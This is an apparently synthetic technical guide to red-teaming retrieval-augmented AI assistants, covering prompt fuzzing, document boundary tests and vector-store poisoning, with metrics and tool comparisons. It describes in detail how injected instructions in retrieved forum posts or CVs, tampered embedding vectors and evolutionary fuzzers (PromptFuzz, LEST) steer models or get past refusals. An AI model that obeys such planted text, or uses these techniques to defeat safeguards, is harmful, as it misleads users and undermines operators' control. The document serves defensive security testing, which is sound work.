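# Prompt fuzzing, boundary testing and vector poisoning in retrieval-augmented language model systems

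## How retrieval-augmented systems work and where outsiders can write to them

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions by fetching relevant text from a store of documents and giving it to a language model together with the question. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trace the method to work at Facebook AI Research in 2020. It addresses the problems that language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods and lack knowledge beyond their training data. Companies now use RAG for customer support, compliance questions and searches of their own documentation.

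Retrieval lets more people influence an answer. A language model's output depends on how the developers trained and configured the model and on what the user types. When the system retrieves documents, the output also depends on everyone whose writing ends up among them, who may include customers, suppliers and strangers on a forum. Testers probe this exposure by varying what the user types (prompt fuzzing), varying the documents that reach the model (boundary testing), and planting material in the store that the documents come from (vector poisoning).

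### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a company sells household goods online and runs an assistant on its website. A customer asks how long customers have to claim a refund. The right answer is in the company's refund policy, a PDF that allows 30 days from delivery. The assistant's documents, together called the corpus, also include help-centre articles, a handbook that only support staff may read, and a public forum where customers answer one another's questions.

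*When Knowledge Changes* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) divides the work of a RAG system into an indexing phase, which runs before anyone asks a question, and an answering phase, which runs for each question. Indexing begins with parsing, in which software extracts plain text from sources such as PDFs, web pages and forums, and drops menus, layout and boilerplate. The parser can extract text that a person looking at the page can't see, such as white text on a white background.

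The system then cuts each document into chunks, short pieces that it stores and retrieves as units. In the hosted service described in OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide, chunks are 800 tokens long by default (a token is a word or part of one), and each overlaps the next by 400 tokens. At those settings, nearly every sentence of a long document appears in two chunks. Mu and colleagues point out that large chunks can blur a passage's central idea, while small ones can break up its meaning. If a cut falls between the 30-day rule and the sentence that exempts sale items, the assistant may retrieve the rule without the exemption.

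Next, an embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers built so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. OpenAI's guide illustrates the advantage over keyword matching with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing scores 65% on embedding similarity, though it shares no words with the question. Of the three candidates, a sentence about eating a moon cake has the most words in common with the question but scores only 28%.

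A vector store holds each chunk of text with its embedding vector, but an ordinary store does not guarantee that the two match. An auditor can recompute the vectors from the text and compare them with the stored ones, but vector databases usually compress what they hold, so the audit has to tolerate small differences. In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) exploited that tolerance by altering only the vectors of harmless text, so a reviewer who read the text would find nothing wrong. On a compressed index of 57,638 documents, every altered vector passed the audit, and the attacker's document ranked first for 25% of the targets.

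When the customer's question arrives, many systems rewrite it before searching, so the refund question might become "refund claim period". The retriever embeds the query with the same model that embedded the chunks and returns the *k* most similar chunks, called the top *k*. *k* is small compared with the size of most stores. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search* guide describes a tool that passed at most 20 chunks to its main models. The tool also ran a keyword search alongside the embedding search and combined the results. It was part of an interface that OpenAI scheduled for shutdown in August 2026.

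A second model, called a reranker, may then reorder the retrieved chunks. It processes the query and each chunk together, which is slower than comparing stored vectors but better at distinguishing a chunk that answers the question from one that only mentions refunds. Finally, a template combines the company's instructions, the remaining chunks and the question into one prompt, and the language model generates the answer.

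Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compress the answering phase into a single expression:

R = LLM(p, q, E(q, D))

Here R is the answer, p the company's instructions (the system prompt), q the question, D the corpus and E(q, D) the top *k* texts for that question. The company writes p, the user writes q, and everyone who contributes a document writes part of D. D affects the answer only through E, so a document that never reaches the top *k* has no effect.

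### How the search decides what is similar

"Most similar" needs a formula, and two are common. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them number by number and adds up the results:

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The division removes the effect of length, so the score depends only on the angle between the vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *Unsupervised Domain Adaption for Neural Information Retrieval* (2023) notes that the dot product also depends on the scale of the vectors.

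The two measures can rank the same passages differently. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the refund question became (1, 0), the refund clause (0.9, 0.1) and a forum post (3, 3). The post scores higher by dot product (3 to 0.9), but the clause scores higher by cosine similarity (0.99 to 0.71). The clause's vector is about 6 degrees from the question's, while the post's is 45 degrees away and scores higher by dot product only because it is longer.

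Under the dot product, an attacker can raise a text's ranking by pointing its vector closer to the question's or by making the vector longer. Cosine similarity ignores length, so only the first method works against it. Zhang and colleagues found retrieval by dot product more susceptible to poisoning than retrieval by cosine, especially when the attacker had access to the retriever's parameters, and they think the missing normalisation is the likely reason.

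The formulas give the same number if every vector has length 1. OpenAI's embeddings have length 1 by default, according to the company's *Embeddings FAQ*. A tester should still check the lengths, since a store can hold vectors from another model or vectors that somebody wrote into it directly.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that cosine scores between learned embeddings can be arbitrary even where the dot products are well defined, because training can leave the scaling of the embeddings partly undetermined. So a score of 0.8 has no fixed meaning across models, and a threshold tuned on one embedding model needs retesting on another.

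### Instructions and documents in one stream of text

Suppose the search has returned the refund clause and two forum posts. The model receives them in the same prompt as the company's instructions. Older software such as a database can keep commands and data apart by using parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never executes what a visitor types into a form. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that language models have no equivalent, because they only process a sequence of tokens and predict the next one.

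Developers mark the parts of that sequence with role tags, which separate the system's instructions from the user's messages and from outside content such as web pages. They also train models to give each role a different authority. The tags make a model more likely to respect these roles but don't enforce them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained classifiers on models' internal activations to measure which role a model assigned to a piece of text. They found that models represented text that sounded like a user's request as user text, even inside tags that marked it as outside content. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. Delimiters and written warnings have the same limitation as role tags. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack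 Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes them as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an outsider's instruction. It is direct when the user types it, as when a customer follows the refund question with an order to disregard the policy and promise the money back. It is indirect when it is in content that the model reads. David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application. In the refund case, a forum post might include a sentence meant for the assistant rather than for other customers. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the risk list of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), adds that the text can be invisible to people as long as the model parses it.

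*Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) stresses that indirect injection arrives through retrieval, not through the user's query. A filter that inspects only what users type will miss it. The user who triggers the attack has typically done so innocently, by asking an ordinary question.

A document can also do harm without containing any instruction. If a forum post falsely claims that the refund period is now 90 days, the model may repeat the claim because it looks like evidence. An injection filter that looks for commands would find none in such a post.

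It is hard to tell how often this happens in practice. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners put prompt injection first on OWASP's list for the third year running, although a ranking by recorded incidents would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP attributes the difference to teams working hard to prevent injection, so that fewer clear cases reach public databases. That is plausible, and it also means that incident counts are a poor guide to how well a particular system would withstand an attack. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026) reports that the 2026 list has a separate category for vector and embedding weaknesses.

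### Three surfaces and the tests that reach them

What separates the three practices is the thing the tester controls.

In prompt fuzzing, the tester controls the prompt. Fuzzing comes from software testing, where a tool generates large numbers of unusual or malformed inputs, feeds them to a program and records the ones that cause a crash or another failure. It is good at finding faults that nobody thought to look for. Prompt fuzzing feeds automatically generated prompts to a language model system and records the ones that produce a wrong or forbidden answer.

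In boundary testing, the tester controls the retrieved documents. One test might change the policy from 30 days to 45 and check that the answer changes to match. Another might add a page about delivery times and check that the answer stays the same. Kim and colleagues change either the source documents before chunking or the retrieved text just before it reaches the model. Changing the retrieved text is less realistic, but it isolates the model because retrieval has already finished and cannot have caused any change in the answer. Boundary tests also check who may retrieve which documents, since a customer's question should never retrieve the staff handbook, for example.

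In vector poisoning, the tester controls the contents of the store or of the sources that feed it. They plant a poisoned entry, which may be a text or a bare vector, and ask the refund question in the ordinary way. The entry has to rank in the top *k* and then influence the model's answer.

A tester can use the same forum post in both of the last two practices and compare the results. If the post changes the answer when the tester gives it directly to the model, but the search never retrieves it when the tester publishes it on the forum, the model is vulnerable and the search is protecting the system. The next change of embedding model may remove that protection.

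The table shows where each practice fits in the pipeline. The stages roughly follow those in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

| Stage | In the refund example | Who can write there | Practice that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources and parsing | Policy, help articles, handbook and forum become plain text | Staff, and anyone with a forum account | Vector poisoning |
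| Chunking, embedding, storage | Chunks and their vectors enter the store | Anyone with access to the indexing software or the store | Vector poisoning |
| Question and rewriting | "How long do I have to claim a refund?" | The customer | Prompt fuzzing |
| Search and reranking | The top *k* chunks come back | Nobody directly; the question and the store determine the result | Boundary testing of who may retrieve what |
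| Prompt assembly and generation | Instructions, chunks and question become one prompt, then an answer | The customer, and the authors of the retrieved chunks | Boundary testing of what documents may change; prompt fuzzing |

Attack research has concentrated on the top of this table. Of the 64 attack studies that Xu and colleagues selected, 42 act mainly by poisoning knowledge before retrieval. Only four of their 56 defence studies act mainly at that point. The gap is wide, although their selection does not cover every study in the field.

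*Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports weaknesses on all three surfaces of a working system. Ask Astro is an open-source support assistant for users of the workflow software Apache Airflow. It indexed official documentation as well as Stack Overflow threads and GitHub issues, where outsiders can post. The most severe finding was that an attacker could post a false discussion shortly before the assistant collected new documents and delete it shortly afterwards. Forum moderators would see nothing, but the text would stay in the store because no process removed documents that had been deleted at the source.

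The assistant also joined retrieved documents into one unstructured text, so a commenter who imitated its template could forge a whole thread with a false official author. A third flaw, in the software that queried the vector store, could have exposed private documents to users of a public chatbot if those documents and the chatbot's data were in the same database.

The fourth finding was a direct prompt injection, and Trail of Bits rated it low. The vulnerable prompt only reworded questions for the search step, so an attacker could use the injection to run up the company's bill but not to change an answer.

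## Planning the test: attackers, test copies and pass criteria

Before running any tests, a tester writes a threat model, a short statement of who might attack the system, what they can change, what they know and what they want. The threat model determines which tests are worth running. For example, an attack that works only for someone who can read the whole corpus is weak evidence of what a stranger with a forum account could do.

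### Writing the threat model

The simplest starting point is a list of sources. For the refund assistant it might look like this:

| Source | Who can write to it | What an attacker there might want |
|---|---|---|
| Refund policy | A few staff, or anyone who takes over one of their accounts | A false refund period in every answer |
| Help-centre articles | Support staff and outside contractors | Customers sent to a fake support address |
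| Staff handbook | Support managers | Little, since the larger risk is that customers read it |
| Public forum | Anyone with an account | A false refund period, praise for a product, or an assistant that stops answering |

For the last column, Zhang and colleagues distinguish three attacker goals in their benchmark of poisoning attacks, RAG Security Bench. In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks certain questions and a false answer for each, such as a 90-day refund period. In a denial-of-service attack, the goal is to make the system reply "I don't know" to the chosen questions. In a trigger-based denial of service, the attacker picks a phrase, such as a product name, and wants a refusal whenever a question contains it. Ordinary testing easily misses a trigger, because the assistant works normally on questions without the phrase. An attacker could also tie a false answer to a trigger, so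 a tester may want to add that case.

The benchmark also sorts attackers by what they know, including whether they know the contents of the corpus and the questions they are targeting. In the white-box setting, they can read the retriever's parameters but not change them. In the black-box setting, they can neither read the parameters nor send the retriever queries. They can't see inside the language model in either setting. The benchmark's three denial-of-service attacks need only the targeted question, while its three trigger-based attacks need the retriever's parameters but not the exact question.

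A company that uses a freely downloadable embedding model should assume the white-box setting, since an attacker can run the same model. The black-box setting gives the attacker less access than most public assistants do. Anyone can ask the refund assistant a question, and if it cites its sources, they can see which pages it retrieved. A realistic threat model therefore needs an intermediate attacker, who cannot read the parameters but can ask as many questions as they like.

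Knowing the question in advance helped an attacker get planted text retrieved in tests reported in the documentation of raginject, an open-source tool for testing RAG systems. The tool planted altered copies of real pages in a corpus of 3,914 pages, and these copies reached the top four results about half the time. When the tool put the expected question at the start of each copy, the copies reached the top four in 12 of 12 probes.

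Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who adds text rather than vectors and cannot change what users ask. The refund company should also include an attacker who is a customer typing a malicious prompt, and one with write access to the store who alters only the vectors, as Feretzakis and Papaspyridis did.

A description of an attacker can be three sentences long: "Anyone with a forum account can publish up to five posts a day. They know how customers phrase refund questions but cannot read the embedding model. They want the assistant to promise refunds after 90 days." From this, the tester knows how many poisoned posts to plant, which information to use in writing them and which answer to look for.

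### What attackers have done outside the laboratory

The best count of real attempts is for a related technique. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes web pages with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All were real businesses, including one security vendor. Marketers can install a ready-made plugin that does this.

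Microsoft counted attempts and gives no success rate. It reports that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier. The prompts also reach an assistant's memory through a user's click, not through a shared corpus. The count does show that ordinary companies will plant text to be recommended more often, and a forum or review site that feeds a RAG system gives them another place to do it.

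Criminal use seems to be rarer. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, says that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning broadly and that most demonstrations come from researchers. This is one practitioner's view, and it fits Microsoft's finding if "attackers" excludes marketers. Kasabji adds that such an attack may involve no malware or stolen password for security software to detect. We would therefore expect few reports even if the attacks were fairly common. It makes sense for the refund company to start with the sources that outsiders can already write to and where they have something to sell.

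### Labels for the findings

Security teams often classify their findings using OWASP's top ten. For the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) tested its experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents for the first time. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a guide by a company that sells security tests, the experts' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incident record for one quarter.

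Three of the categories cover most of the tests described here. Eric (2026), in *RAG 架構的攻擊面全解*, a Chinese-language engineering article on the attack surface of RAG, uses OWASP's entries to separate them by the point at which the system fails:

- LLM01:2026, Prompt Injection, applies when the system retrieves a malicious chunk during a question and the chunk tries to change the model's task.
- LLM05:2026, Data and Model Poisoning, applies when someone contaminates data or a model lastingly, whether during ingestion, storage or training.
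- LLM09:2026, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, applies to failures of the similarity search itself, including manipulated rankings, text recovered from embeddings and searches that return another customer's documents.

One forum post can fall under all three categories if it stays in the store, outranks the real policy through a manipulated vector and contains an instruction. The report should then list each failure separately, because each needs a different fix. It should also give the year of the edition. Respan notes that the category numbers changed between editions and that vector weaknesses were LLM08 in 2025.

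### An isolated copy and harmless markers

The tester should plant documents in a copy of the system, not the one customers use. A planted document in the live store can reach a real customer before anyone removes it, and removal may fail. In the Ask Astro audit, text stayed in the store after its author had deleted it from the forum. The copy needs its own credentials and store, and any function that sends emails or issues refunds should only record what it would have done.

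The copy must otherwise use the same parser, chunk size, embedding model, index settings, *k*, reranker and prompt template as the original. Corpus size matters too, because a planted post in a store of 50 documents has little competition and will rank high. According to raginject's documentation, generic planted documents often rank below the real pages in a large corpus. A tester who shrinks the corpus to save money will therefore tend to overestimate the retrieval rate. If the original documents contain personal data, invented records of similar length and subject can replace them.

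The planted documents need only harmless markers. To test for injection, the tester writes an instruction to output a made-up word that occurs nowhere else in the corpus. To test for false claims, they choose a distinctive false fact, such as a refund period of 37 days rather than 90, because 90 might also occur in a genuine warranty page. A fake password, known as a canary, shows whether confidential text gets into answers.

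Eric used such markers on a refund policy that also allowed 30 days. The test compared three conditions, with five runs of each. In the first, the clean condition, the corpus held only the policy. In the second, it also held a malicious document, but the system passed only the top chunk to the model, and that chunk came from the policy. In the third, the system passed the top two chunks, so the malicious one reached the model. For each run, Eric recorded whether the marker was in the corpus, the retrieved chunks, the request sent to the model and the answer.

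All 15 runs followed the expected path. In the five runs where the model received the malicious text, it gave the right answer and did not obey the instruction in it. Without the record of the request, a reader could not have told these five runs from the five in which the text never reached the model. Eric ranked chunks by shared words instead of embeddings, which made the path easy to control but does not show how a real retriever would have ranked them.

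Two of Eric's precautions are worth copying. Eric defined success before the results came in, then read every answer by hand. Reading by hand helps because an exact search for the marker will miss a paraphrase and raise a false alarm when the model quotes the malicious instruction to refuse it.

The clean runs are the baseline. If the assistant gives the wrong refund period in 4% of clean runs, then a 4% error rate after planting a post is no evidence that the attack worked. Both rates need repeated runs because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A new document may also take minutes to enter the index, and if the tester asks before then, the system will appear to have resisted the attack. The workflow in Microsoft's *XPIA*, a guide to testing AI agents through their data sources, includes a step that waits until the planted content is ready.

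### What to measure

The retrieval rate is the share of attempts in which the planted entry reaches the top *k*. The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's intended output. For a set Q of questions, each with an intended answer aᵢ, and a store D to which the attacker has added the texts P, the measure is:

ASR = (1/|Q|) × Σ 1[LLM(p, qᵢ, E(qᵢ, D ∪ P)) = aᵢ]

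The bracket equals 1 when the answer matches the attacker's and 0 otherwise. A person or program has to decide whether two differently worded answers match, and different judges can disagree. Zhang and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge.

When an attack has to pass through the search, its success rate is the retrieval rate multiplied by the share of retrieved entries that take effect. A tester should record both. In a sample report from raginject's documentation, the search returned 19 of 52 planted documents (37%) and the system obeyed 11 of those 19 (58%), so the attack succeeded in 11 of 52 attempts (21%). A tester who saw only the 21% might credit the model with resisting most attacks, when most of them had never reached it.

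Clean accuracy is the share of questions that the system answers correctly when nobody has planted anything. Measuring it helps catch defences that stop attacks by making the assistant useless. Accuracy on the poisoned copy has to be measured separately, because it can't be worked out from the attack success rate. In one of the benchmark's tests, the system gave the attacker's answer 62% of the time and the right answer 27% of the time, so the other 11% were neither.

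Filters for detecting poisoned entries need their own measures. The miss rate is the share of poisoned entries that the filter lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean entries that it blocks. Suppose a store holds 100,000 clean entries and 10 poisoned ones, and a filter has a miss rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The filter catches 9 of the 10 poisoned entries but also blocks 1,000 clean ones. More than 99% of the blocked entries are clean, so someone has to review them all or the system loses that content.

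Many detectors score each item and block those above a threshold the operator chooses. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the probability that a random poisoned item scores higher than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose two poisoned items score 0.9 and 0.6, while four clean ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The poisoned item scores higher in 7 of the 8 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. A threshold of 0.8 misses one of the two poisoned items and blocks no clean ones, while a threshold of 0.5 catches both and blocks a quarter of the clean items. The AUROC is the same in both cases, so a report should also give the miss rate and false-positive rate at the threshold the company will use.

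### How many runs are enough

If a failure has probability p on each try and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a failure rate of 1% and 300 tries, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. By the same calculation, if 300 tries produce no failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries, although that formula overestimates it when there are very few tries.

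| Independent tries, none failing | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance of having seen a 1% failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 5% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 39% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

The top row applies to Eric's five exposed runs. Alone, those runs are compatible with a model that obeys the malicious document more than four times in ten. Even 300 clean tries may be too few for a busy system, because at 10,000 questions a day, a 1% failure rate means 100 bad answers.

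Independence is the weak point of the calculation when the prompts come from a fuzzer. A fuzzer makes new prompts by altering old ones, and variants of one prompt tend to pass or fail together. Suppose 300 prompts are variants of 10 originals, 30 from each. If all the variants of an original always behaved alike, the tester would in effect have made 10 tries, and the bound would rise from 1% to 26%. Real cases lie in between. Survey statisticians use an approximation for the effective number of tries, where m is the number of variants per original and ρ the correlation between their results:

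n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Even a mild correlation of 0.1 makes the 300 tries equivalent to about 77 independent ones, which puts the bound near 4%. Adding originals helps much more than adding variants of each.

The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the sample. An attacker searches for prompts that work rather than drawing them at random, and may find one that succeeds every time even if the system's average failure rate is far below 1%.

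### Setting the pass criteria

The tester should write down the pass criteria before the first run, so that nobody loosens them to excuse a bad result. Some criteria allow no exceptions: the system fails if a customer's question retrieves even one chunk of the staff handbook, because ordinary access rules should make that impossible. A criterion for model behaviour needs a number of tries and a limit on failures, such as no answer of "37 days" in 300 independently written questions.

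A limit on lost accuracy has to allow for chance. With 200 questions and an accuracy of about 90%, the standard error is roughly 2 percentage points, so a 2-point drop after adding a filter may be random variation. Testers can make a more precise comparison by asking the same 200 questions before and after adding the filter, then counting the answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

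The criteria should also cover what happens after an attack succeeds. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP advises designing the surrounding system on the assumption that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions. A test of the refund assistant could check that it cannot issue a refund by itself, even when it has promised one.

A test that never reached its target should be recorded as untested rather than passed. raginject follows this rule by leaving unretrieved documents out of its score. But the passing score in its sample settings is 0.8, so a system that retrieved all 52 built-in attacks could obey 10 of them and still pass.

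### Choosing a tool

Four open-source tools are often mentioned for this work. The most important features for testing a RAG system are whether the tool writes to the store that the system searches and whether it checks retrieval separately from the answer.

| Tool | Writes to the real store | Checks retrieval separately |
|---|---|---|
| garak | No, according to raginject's comparison | No, its detectors judge outputs |
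| PyRIT | Yes, by uploading a file through the application | Not in its documented examples |
| Promptfoo | No, the tester loads the documents it generates | Only if the tester adds the check |
| raginject | Yes, in one of its two modes | Yes, from the sources that the system returns |

garak is a general scanner with more than 190 probes, which send simulated attacks to a bare model or a whole application. It suits tests of the prompt better than tests of the corpus. The entry on writing to the store comes from a comparison that raginject's developers published in October 2026, which also describes garak's tests for instructions hidden in documents as single prompts.

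The same comparison lists writing to the real store as "not built in" for PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit, but PyRIT's documentation contradicts this. *Cross-domain Prompt Injection (XPIA) Workflow* uploads a file to cloud storage and has the target system summarise it. *Cross-domain Prompt Injection (XPIA)* uploads a manipulated résumé to a recruitment assistant, which Kutal (2025) describes as a RAG system with a real vector store. PyRIT then searches for candidates and counts the attack as successful if the planted one comes first. If a system has no automatic interface, PyRIT can pause while the operator triggers the system by hand and pastes in the output.

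In its default mode, raginject gives the planted document straight to the model and skips the search. Its other mode writes the document to the store, asks the question, checks whether the document is among the returned sources and then deletes the document. This check works only if the system reports its sources. The attacks are fixed, so two runs are easy to compare, but the tool will not discover new attacks. In one setting, raginject plants an altered copy of a real page and leaves the original in place, so the model may receive both. A successful attack in this setting is still a valid finding, but a failed one is weaker evidence because the original may have offset the altered copy.

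Promptfoo's *RAG Poisoning* describes a command that turns a company's own documents into poisoned versions, which the tester loads into the system. A later scan compares the system's answers with each attack's intended result. The tester can also check retrieval by writing a connector that returns the retrieved documents with each answer, as Promptfoo's *How to red team RAG applications* shows. The poisoning command sends the full text of every document to a remote service and cannot run locally, so a tester should not use it on the staff handbook without permission.

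## Prompt fuzzing: generating and running test prompts

A fuzzer uses the results of earlier prompts to select the next ones, unlike a fixed list of test prompts. For the refund assistant, a tester could start with 50 messages that press for a late refund and let the fuzzer produce thousands of variants overnight.

### The fuzzing loop

A prompt fuzzer repeats a short cycle:

1. The tester collects seeds, which are starting prompts from past tests, public datasets or real customer messages.
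2. The fuzzer selects one seed from this pool, either at random or by favouring seeds that have worked well.
3. A mutator turns the seed into a new variant, called a mutant.
4. The fuzzer sends the mutant to the system and records the output.
5. An oracle decides whether the output is a failure. To detect a leaked password, a text search is enough. To detect an improper refund promise, the tester usually needs a language model or a person.
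6. If the mutant succeeded or came close, the fuzzer adds it to the pool, where it can become the parent of further mutants.
7. The fuzzer stops when it has used up its budget, found enough failures or gone several rounds without progress.

Step 6 lets small changes build on each other. A mutant that gets the assistant to mention a possible exception might lead, after a few more mutations, to one that gets a firm promise.

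Prompt mutators rewrite words and phrases while trying to preserve what the prompt asks for. Fuzzers for ordinary software often flip random bits in a file instead, which works because a program may mishandle almost any malformed input, and a crash is a fault regardless of what the input meant. Randomly changing letters in a prompt mostly produces typos, which either have little effect on the model's response or make the prompt unintelligible.

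A mutation that changes a prompt's meaning can also cause the output to be misjudged. Suppose a seed demands a refund after 60 days and a mutator changes this to 6 days. The assistant correctly agrees to the refund, but an oracle that checks only for agreement records a failure. This is less of a problem when the output alone proves the failure, such as when an answer contains a hidden password.

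### PromptFuzz

*PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) applied this loop to direct prompt injection. It used material from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write instructions to protect an access code and try to break one another's defences. Each defence places some text before the attacker's message and some after it. The fuzzer tried to make the model reveal the code and, in a separate task, output a fixed phrase that grants access. The target model, GPT-3.5, is now several generations old, so the design is more useful today than the success rates.

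PromptFuzz begins with a preparation stage to identify the seeds and mutators worth using. For each task, Yu and colleagues supplied 80 human-written seeds and 50 practice defences. Their five mutators were instructions to a language model to write a similar prompt, combine two prompts, add opening sentences, shorten a prompt or rephrase it. The fuzzer applied every mutator to every seed and ran each mutant against every practice defence.

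Let A(i, j, k) be 1 if the mutant of seed i made by mutator j beats defence k, and 0 otherwise. With S seeds, M mutators and D defences, the scores are:

seed score(i) = Σⱼ Σₖ A(i, j, k) / (M × D)

mutator score(j) = Σᵢ Σₖ A(i, j, k) / (S × D)

The table below is an invented example with three seeds, two mutators and four defences. Each cell in the middle columns shows how many defences that mutant beat.

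| Seed | Rephrase | Expand | Seed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4/8 = 50% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1/8 = 12.5% |
| C | 2 | 3 | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| Mutator score | 3/12 = 25% | 7/12 = 58% | |

If the fuzzer keeps two seeds, it keeps C and A. If it then picks mutators in proportion to their scores, it picks "expand" 70% of the time. These scores are rough. In the actual experiments, each seed's score came from 250 trials but only five mutants, so one lucky rewrite could raise a mediocre seed's score.

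The focus stage spends most of the budget on the 50 best seeds. The fuzzer arranges prompts in a tree, with each mutant below its parent, and works down the tree by choosing the prompt with the highest value of:

success rate + √(2 ln N / n)

Here N is the number of visits to the parent and n is the number of visits to the prompt itself. The second term raises the score of prompts that the fuzzer has rarely tried. For example, if the parent has had 20 visits, a prompt with a 60% success rate after 10 visits scores 1.37. A prompt with a 30% success rate after 2 visits scores 2.03, so the fuzzer tries it next.

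The fuzzer then picks a mutator and gives the rewriting model three successful mutants from the preparation stage as examples. It tests the new mutant against the target defences one by one, and stops once the mutant can no longer reach half the best success rate so far. It does not add abandoned mutants to the pool, even if they beat a few defences.

Yu and colleagues tested the result on 150 defences per task, with up to 150,000 requests per task at a cost of about $30. They compared it with the original seeds and with GPTFuzz, an earlier fuzzer that they adapted to the same tasks and gave the same budget.

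| Prompts | Reveal the code: best single prompt | Reveal the code: all prompts together | Fixed phrase: best single prompt | Fixed phrase: all prompts together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original seeds | 20.7% | 74.7% | 18.0% | 80.0% |
| Adapted GPTFuzz | 35.3% | 80.0% | 52.7% | 94.7% |
| PromptFuzz | 64.9% | 92.9% | 75.3% | 98.5% |

The percentages are shares of defences beaten. The 80 seeds together already beat 75% to 80% of the defences, so the largest gain was in finding single prompts that beat most of the defences by themselves. The fuzzer's prompts together also beat many of the defences that no seed had beaten, 68% of them in the first task and 97% in the second.

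In the fixed-phrase task, removing either seed ranking or the early abandonment of weak mutants lowered the best prompt's success rate from 75% to about 41%. In the other task, the same changes lowered it by only 4 to 6 percentage points.

The best-prompt figures somewhat overstate the fuzzer's performance, because it chose its winners using the same defences it was scored on. Yu and colleagues ran a fairer test by entering ten of the prompts in the live Tensor Trust game, where they ranked 7th of more than 4,000 accounts within two hours. They broke into four of the other nine accounts in the top ten, whereas in the laboratory the five best prompts for each task had together beaten about 85% of the defences. Top-ranked accounts probably have better defences than most, which would explain part of the drop.

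Yu and colleagues also tried to repair the model by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 1,940 examples. About half were ordinary requests, and most of the rest were exercises in following the developer's instructions over conflicting ones. The examples did not include PromptFuzz's own mutants, which the team suggested adding in future rounds. After fine-tuning, the best original seed beat fewer than 5% of the defences in either task. But a new fuzzing run on the fine-tuned model found prompts that each beat more than 10% of the defences and together beat more than 40%. The team ran this test only once because of its cost, but it still shows why a tester should repeat the search after a fix, since the old prompts alone would have made the repair look nearly complete.

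### Testing what the documentation promises

PromptFuzz starts from attacks, but a tester can also start from the developer's claims about the system. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) did this in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, using a framework called LEST. They extracted 56 safety claims from the system cards (documents in which developers describe how their models behave) of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They judged that 29 of the claims could be tested by sending prompts, and an existing benchmark had suitable prompts for only 17 of those. A retailer could test claims in its own documentation the same way, such as a claim that the assistant never promises refunds outside the policy.

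LEST's seeds were 97 benchmark prompts that a model should refuse. Its seven mutators replaced words with near-synonyms, inserted adjectives or adverbs, deleted adjectives or adverbs, changed the first person to the third, changed the third person to the first, paraphrased the prompt, or swapped one social group for another. The fuzzer ran five times, for 20 minutes each time. During these runs it did not use the models' responses, and it added to the pool every mutant that passed its checks.

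Four automatic checks kept only mutants that were grammatical, read about as naturally as their seeds, had an embedding similarity of at least 0.80 to their seeds, and were not near-copies. The similarity check was meant to catch changes of intent and did not apply to swaps of social groups. After a stricter selection, 1,836 mutants remained, and the researchers sent all of them to both models.

The models had refused more than 95% of the seed prompts. Three classifiers judged the new responses by majority vote and flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the seed but complied with a mutant. Human reviewers checked all 312 and confirmed only 19, or 6%. In 159 cases, the mutant had lost the seed's harmful intent despite the similarity check. In another 94, the reviewers found that the model had not really complied.

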